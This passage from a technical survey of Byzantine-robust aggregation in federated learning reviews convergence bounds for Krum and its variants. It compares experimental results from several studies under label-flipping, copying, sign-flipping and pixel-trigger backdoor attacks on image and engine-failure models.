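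Mixing reduces both terms, because both depend on κ. With one attacker among 100 clients, it lowers Krum's κ from 5.9 to 0.56. The first term then falls by a factor of ten, and the second shrinks to any given size in about a tenth as many rounds.

The theorem by Karimireddy and colleagues for bucketing and momentum has the same structure, with cδ in place of κ. With no attackers, it gives the usual rate for plain averaging, where more clients reduce the noise. Plain Krum's bound doesn't have this property.

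The factor of 36 makes the first term a weak bound. In the test-score example with one attacker, Krum with mixing has a bound of 20 points on the distance from the right guess, compared with 3.4 points when the hospitals use all their data and no momentum. Most of the increase comes from the proof, which repeatedly replaces the square of a sum with a multiple of the separate squares. The gaps between hospitals are the same at every guess in this example, so momentum doesn't change them.

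## Experiments on trained models

Proofs cover every possible attack, but their constants often make the bounds much larger than the errors in the worked examples. Experiments measure how much accuracy a model loses, though only for the data and attacks the researchers chose.

### Accuracy without attackers

In 2022 Karimireddy and colleagues trained a small image-recognition network on MNIST with no Byzantine clients. They kept about half as many images of each digit as of the one before, so the most common digit had 500 times as many images as the rarest. Then they sorted the images by digit and gave each client an equal chunk. There were 20 clients according to the main text and 24 according to the appendix. Either way, about half the clients held only the most common digit. The table gives the mean test accuracy over three runs, first with identical data on every client and then with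 the sorted, imbalanced data.

| Rule | Identical data | Sorted, imbalanced data | Sorted, imbalanced data, with bucketing in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% | 98.74% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 93.27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 95.59% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% | 97.34% |
| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 98.75% |

Krum's 89.90% accuracy is worse than it looks because the test images had the same imbalance as the training images. A model that recognized only the most common digit would score about 50%, and one that recognized only the three most common would score about 88%. Krum must therefore have selected clients from several groups during training, but the model still learned little about the rarer digits. Krum's accuracy also had the largest standard deviation in the test, 4.75 percentage points across runs.

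Bucketing recovered about 40% of what Krum had lost, but it helped both medians more. The same researchers also proposed centred clipping, which did best here. With no attackers, a large enough clipping radius hardly changes any update, so centred clipping was probably close to plain averaging in this test.

Krum lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose images are harder to classify. In 2025, Tripathi and colleagues split the dataset among 100 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and had the server sample ten clients per round. Without attackers, Krum's accuracy was 26.8%, compared with 51.7% for Multi-Krum and 57.8% for the geometric median. These figures are averages over all training rounds, including the early ones, so the final models did better. The study has no plain-averaging baseline, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the geometric median lost.

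Tripathi and colleagues then added two attackers and tried six attacks. Krum's accuracy was between 26.4% and 27.8% under all of them, almost the same as without an attack. Its low accuracy in this experiment therefore came almost entirely from returning a single client's update when clients' data differed.

### Which clients Krum selected

Karimireddy and colleagues also recorded how often Krum selected each client, but in a run that included attackers. Two of the 20 clients (three, according to the appendix) trained on flipped labels, with every digit y relabelled as 9 − y. The honest clients' images were again sorted by digit. Krum selected an attacker in almost every round. Bucketing in groups of two or three spread the selections more evenly across the clients.

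A likely reason is that the Byzantine clients could use the whole dataset, while each honest client held only one or two digits. An update computed from all ten digits may lie near the centre of the honest updates even if the labels are wrong. As with inner product manipulation, that position can give it a better score than any honest update.

This design gives the attackers an advantage that real attackers might not have, since a hospital that turns hostile has only its own patients' records. But an attacker might obtain a broad public dataset.

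### Attacks on clients with different data

The copying attack, in which Byzantine clients repeat one honest client's update, did even more damage in the 2022 study. With five Byzantine clients among 25, Krum reached 90.36% accuracy on identically distributed data and 37.33% on data sorted by digit. Plain averaging reached 93.20% and 92.73%. On the sorted data, the coordinate-wise median fell to 64.27% and the geometric median to 78.93%. Averaging stayed below 94% because the digits were balanced in this test and training lasted 600 steps instead of 4,500.

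Krum must have selected clients other than the copied one in some rounds, because a model trained only on that client's updates would have learned a single digit and scored about 10%. Bucketing updates in pairs raised Krum's accuracy to 53.15%, still far below plain averaging.

Allouah and colleagues ran a broader test in 2023 to evaluate their own nearest-neighbour mixing. They used 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and split MNIST with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1. The clients sent momentum with β = 0.9. Plain averaging reached 98.03% accuracy without attackers. The table shows Krum's accuracy under five attacks.

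| Attack | What the Byzantine clients send | Krum | Krum with bucketing | Krum with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little is enough | The honest average, shifted slightly in every parameter | 10.19% | 44.78% | 78.30% |
| Inner product manipulation | A negative multiple of the honest average | 10.28% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Label flipping | Updates trained on wrong labels | 12.76% | 56.21% | 93.07% |
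| Sign flipping | Gradients with the sign reversed | 51.17% | 47.54% | 82.44% |
| Copying | An honest client's update | 86.78% | 94.92% | 97.69% |

Three of the five attacks reduced plain Krum's accuracy to roughly that of random guessing, about 10%. Mixing improved Krum's accuracy under every attack. Krum's worst-case accuracy was 70.07% with mixing, 36.10% with bucketing and 10.19% with neither. Mixing also raised the worst-case accuracy of the other three rules in the study to between 75% and 79%, so Krum remained the weakest of the four.

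The comparison put bucketing at a disadvantage. After bucketing, the median and the trimmed mean gave identical results, which implies that the server formed nine group averages from the 17 clients, mostly in pairs. Four attackers can corrupt four of these nine averages, and the selected update is then guaranteed only one honest neighbour. Under the theorem for bucketing, the server wouldn't bucket with this share of attackers.

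Each figure is also the highest test accuracy that the model reached at any point in 800 steps, averaged over five runs. A server training a model in practice couldn't pick that point, because it would need to know the test results. Reporting the peak makes every rule look better, especially when accuracy rises and then collapses. This may be one reason why copying lowered Krum's accuracy so much less here than in 2022. Other reasons may be that the clients used momentum and that the Dirichlet split was less extreme than sorting by digit.

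### SpectralKrum and the truncated-quadratic rule

More recent studies have compared Krum with new rules introduced in the same studies. One such rule, SpectralKrum by Tripathi and colleagues, projects updates onto a few directions taken from earlier rounds before scoring them. The table gives its results from the CIFAR-10 experiment with two attackers, again averaged over all rounds. In adaptive steering, the attackers try to keep their updates within the range that SpectralKrum treats as normal.

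| Rule | Label flipping | Adaptive steering | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.1% | 39.6% | 52.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.8% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 50.4% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| SpectralKrum | 39.0% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Krum | 27.3% | 26.4% | 26.4% |

SpectralKrum beat plain Krum by a wide margin, but it also averages several updates, so Multi-Krum is the fairer comparison. Multi-Krum scored higher than SpectralKrum in six of the seven settings, including the one without an attack, and matched it in the seventh. SpectralKrum's advantage over Krum therefore probably comes from averaging rather than its new way of measuring distance. Tripathi and colleagues don't claim that their rule is generally better, and they report that label flipping defeats it because the bad updates stay within the directions it treats as normal. SpectralKrum was also slow, taking 1,312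 milliseconds per round against 7 for Krum and 8 for Multi-Krum, on a network with only about 10,000 parameters.

Wang and colleagues proposed a rule in 2026 based on a truncated-quadratic loss. The server starts from a guess at the average and repeatedly moves it toward the updates within a certain radius, ignoring all others. It estimates the radius from medians of the updates. They tested the rule against six others on MNIST with 20 clients and on CIFAR-10 with 25. They sorted half of the MNIST images and 40% of the CIFAR-10 images by label and spread the rest evenly. They used the variant of Krum that counts one more neighbour.

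The paper tests six attacks and reports a worst case for each rule, but its worst-case column doesn't always contain the lowest accuracy in the row. With seven attackers on MNIST, for example, it lists 66.0% for Krum, although the copying attack reduced Krum's accuracy to 65.0%. The table below therefore gives the lowest accuracy under any of the six attacks.

| Data and attackers | Krum | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Truncated-quadratic rule |
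|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 of 20 | 12.6% | 88.1% | 21.6% | 95.0% |
| MNIST, 6 of 20 | 50.3% | 86.8% | 9.6% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, 7 of 20 | 65.0% | 57.8% | 9.5% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 of 25 | 35.1% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 of 25 | 39.9% | 51.2% | 53.3% | 68.2% |

The MNIST results are too erratic to support the apparent improvement in Krum's worst case as attackers are added. With seven attackers reversing the gradient, Krum averaged 66.0% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 48.6 points. Three runs would give those figures if two reached about 94% and one stayed at 10%. Krum probably withstood the attack in some runs and failed completely in others, depending on chance.

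With two attackers sending random noise, Krum reached 52.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the geometric median reached 72.0%. Krum usually rejects random noise easily, so most of this gap probably comes from its use of only one honest update per round. On MNIST, Krum was less than a point below the geometric median under the same attack.

The researchers also chose how strong the attacks were. For inner product manipulation, Wang and colleagues made the attackers' vectors much longer than the honest updates because they thought the earlier strength was too weak to produce an outlier. With five attackers on MNIST, Krum resisted this version well, at 93.1%, but the Huber rule, a relative of centred clipping, fell to 32.3%. Karimireddy and colleagues had used a vector only a tenth as long as the honest average, small enough to blend in with honest updates. Two studies of the same attack can therefore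 rank the rules differently if they use different strengths.

### ArKrum and a near majority of attackers

*Secure and Private Federated Learning* (Yang and Imam, 2025) proposes ArKrum, which estimates the number of attackers instead of asking the server to supply it. For each update, the server sorts the distances to the other updates and drops any that exceed the median by more than the median exceeds the smallest. It then finds where the remaining distances jump, treats the updates beyond that point as Byzantine, and computes a Krum score. The server averages the updates closest to the one with the lowest score.

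Yang and Imam's experiments had 100 clients, 48 of them Byzantine, the most that Krum allows. They used MNIST and Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled positive or negative, and compared a nearly even split of the data among clients (α = 10) with a less even one (α = 0.5). When attackers sent large random vectors or added random noise to their updates, ArKrum and Multi-Krum were the most accurate and stable rules on both datasets. Krum did worse, particularly with the less even split, but still beat plain averaging. The paper presents these comparisons as accuracy curves, without a table of figures.

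Every version of Krum failed against label flipping on both datasets, even when the clients' data were similar. Plain averaging also failed, except on MNIST with the less even split. Yang and Imam suggest that honest updates in that case already differed so much that the flipped labels changed little, but they didn't test this. The exception fits Peng and colleagues' theorem that plain averaging can beat robust rules when attackers corrupt only labels, although the theorem doesn't explain why averaging failed in the other three cases.

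With 100 clients and f = 48, each score covers 50 neighbours. An attacker's score can include the 47 other attackers, so it needs to include only three honest updates. Suppose that the squared distance between an attacker's update and an honest one is twice that between two honest updates. Krum then selects an attacker's update if the attackers' updates are only about 6% closer to one another, in squared distance, than the honest updates are. Yang and Imam's MNIST attackers relabelled the digits 0 to 4 as 9 to 5, which left only five labels in their data and may have made their updates more alike.

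The experiment is a fair test of Krum with about as many attackers as its guarantee allows, where one would expect it to be fragile. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, in which attackers are usually a smaller share of the clients.

### LiBRA and a condition for excluding every attacker

*LIBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026), the most recent of these studies, runs Krum, Multi-Krum or Bulyan on the distances between small "fingerprints" of the clients' models instead of the distances between their updates. To make a fingerprint, each client adjusts random inputs until its model assigns them strongly to each class in turn, then records the model's average output for each class. For ten classes this gives 100 numbers, however large the model is. Each client sends its fingerprint along with its update, and the server aggregates the selected clients' updates as usual.

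Tijani and colleagues give a condition under which selection admits no Byzantine client, whether the distances come from updates or from fingerprints. Suppose that in a given round no two honest clients are more than Δ apart, and that every attacker is at least (1+γ)Δ from every honest client. An honest client can fill its neighbourhood with other honest clients, so its score is at most (n−f−2)Δ². An attacker has at most f−1 accomplices, so its score includes at least n−2f−1 honest clients and is at least (n−2f−1)(1+γ)²Δ². Krum therefore selects an honest client if

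(1+γ)² > (n−f−2)/(n−2f−1)

With ten clients and f = 2, the condition requires attackers to be about 10% further from the honest clients than the honest clients are from one another. For the iterated version of Multi-Krum, the condition uses the number of clients left in the last run instead of n, because it is hardest to meet there. If the server selects three of ten clients, eight are left and the margin rises to 16%. With 100 clients and f = 48, attackers would have to be more than four times as far from the honest clients as the two most distant honest clients are from each other, which is unlikely for label flippers.

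The condition can hold when clients' data differ, but it is much harder to meet, because Δ is the distance between the two most different honest clients. The mean test scores in Brussels and Prague are 10.9 points apart. In a federation of ten hospitals that included these two, the condition would cover only attackers whose updates differed from every honest hospital's by about 12 points or more. An attacker that copies an honest client never meets the condition. The server can't check whether the condition holds, because it doesn't know which clients are honest. Even when it holds, Krum's output may be far from the honest average, as in the example with groups of six and four honest clients.

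All the experiments used identical data. Of the 100 clients, 25 were Byzantine. The server drew ten clients per round, or 12 for Bulyan, and exactly two of those drawn were attackers. In the attacks that were hardest for averaging, the attackers planted a backdoor by training the model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contained a small pattern of pixels. The table shows the results for a one-pixel pattern on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network.

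| Rule | Accuracy on normal images | Success of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 98.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.9% | 98.7% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 78.2% | 90.0% |
| Krum | 71.4% | 10.6% |
| Krum on fingerprints | 76.9% | 9.9% |
| Multi-Krum, three clients | 77.4% | 10.4% |
| Multi-Krum on fingerprints | 81.1% | 10.3% |
| Bulyan | 71.9% | 52.8% |
| Bulyan on fingerprints | 74.9% | 10.2% |

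Krum did much better here than in the experiments on differing data. Krum and Multi-Krum blocked the backdoor completely, since it succeeded only about as often as it would by chance, which is 10% with ten classes. Tijani and colleagues also counted how often each rule admitted an attacker in the last ten rounds of every run. Krum and Multi-Krum, whether applied to updates or to fingerprints, admitted none in 90 rounds for each of the four attacks. Bulyan admitted at least one attacker in 24 of the 90 rounds with the one-pixel backdoor and in five with the nine-pixel one.

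The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median, which use every client's update, failed against both backdoors, probably because the attackers' small, consistent changes didn't stand out in any single parameter. Krum and Multi-Krum excluded the attackers' updates entirely.

Krum was less accurate than plain averaging on normal images, by more than ten points on CIFAR-10, although all clients had the same data, and by about two points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Averaging three selected clients recovered more than half of the gap on CIFAR-10. Using fingerprints raised the accuracy of Krum and Multi-Krum in all 11 settings where the attack succeeded against plain averaging, by a median of 4.2 points for Krum and 3.6 for Multi-Krum. Bulyan did not improve consistently.

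Fingerprints have not yet been proven secure against a determined attacker. A client computes its own fingerprint, so a Byzantine client could send a false one. Tijani and colleagues also point out that a model with millions of parameters can change in millions of directions that leave its 100-number fingerprint almost unchanged. They leave both attacks to future work, along with tests on clients whose data differ.

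### An application with four aircraft fleets

In the August 2026 study by Mitra and colleagues, four simulated airlines trained a model on data from a NASA simulator to predict engine failures. Each airline had 50 simulated engines in the main experiment. At some airlines, engines failed only through compressor wear, while at others they could also fail in the fan. This division has a physical meaning, unlike a Dirichlet split.

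Even without an attack, the fleets differed enough that averaging the four honest models was hardly better than letting each airline train alone. Sharing most of the network but letting each airline keep its own final layers closed about 70% of the gap between training alone and training on pooled data.

The researchers then compared plain averaging, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and Krum under five attacks. The most worrying was a backdoor that used a pattern of sensor values to hide an approaching failure. It succeeded 94.9% of the time against plain averaging, while accuracy on normal data didn't measurably change, so an airline that checked only that accuracy would have missed the attack. Krum cut the success rate to about a tenth of that.

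Krum was also the only one of the four rules to withstand two coordinated attackers, even though four clients are too few for its guarantee to hold with f = 1. As explained earlier, it would have failed if the attackers had sent identical vectors.

Letting each airline keep its own final layers did not protect against the backdoor, because the attack worked through the shared part of the network. When Mitra and colleagues applied Krum to that shared part, the backdoor succeeded only 2.8% of the time, though this reduced accuracy slightly. This suggests that when clients' data differ, one practical approach is to apply Krum to the shared layers and let each client adapt the rest to its own data. But the experiment had only four clients, so it can't show how well the combination would work in a larger federation.

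### What the experiments can and cannot show

The table summarises the designs. In six of the seven studies, the researchers tested their own new rules or repairs. In the seventh, Mitra and colleagues tested their own combination of two existing methods.

| Study | Clients per round | Byzantine clients | Data and how they were split | Researchers' own proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karimireddy and colleagues | 20 to 25 | 0 to 5 | MNIST, sorted by digit | Bucketing, centred clipping |
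| Allouah and colleagues | 17 | 4 | MNIST, Dirichlet | Nearest-neighbour mixing |
| Tripathi and colleagues | 10 of 100 | 2 | CIFAR-10, Dirichlet | SpectralKrum |
| Yang and Imam | 100 | 48 | MNIST and tweets, Dirichlet | ArKrum |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 or 25 | 2 to 7 | MNIST and CIFAR-10, partly sorted | Truncated-quadratic rule |
| Tijani and colleagues | 10 or 12 of 100 | 2 | Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, identical | LiBRA |
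| Mitra and colleagues | 4 | 1 or 2 | Simulated engines, by type of failure | Krum with separate final layers |

None of these studies used data from separate real institutions. Sorting by digit makes clients differ more than most real ones do, since few hospitals see only one disease. Like a Dirichlet split, though, it varies only the mix of classes. The medical datasets that Cyffers and colleagues assembled would allow a more realistic test. Yang and Imam could also have treated each tweet's author as a client.

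The experiments used few clients compared with a phone network, and the sampling was more favorable to the server than it would be in practice. Tijani and colleagues put exactly two attackers in every round. If the server had instead drawn ten clients at random from the same 100, of which 25 were Byzantine, 48% of rounds would have had more than two attackers, and 21% would have had more than three, the most that Krum allows among ten clients. A larger sample would reduce this risk, but the server would have to compute many more distances.

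Most of the tests also gave the server the correct value of f, which it wouldn't know in practice. When Wang and colleagues instead set f to the largest value that a rule could handle, their own rule was almost unaffected, but Krum and the trimmed mean did badly under some attacks. Comparisons that use the true f therefore favour rules that depend on it, including Krum.

The lowest accuracy on a fixed list of attacks is only an upper limit on the accuracy under the worst attack, because someone who knows the rule can design an attack for it. Mitra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Foroughi and colleagues in which attackers poisoned only a few layers of a network. The backdoor succeeded up to 97% of the time and got past Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean without reducing normal accuracy. Mitra and colleagues expect that their own Krum defence would probably fail against such an attack too.
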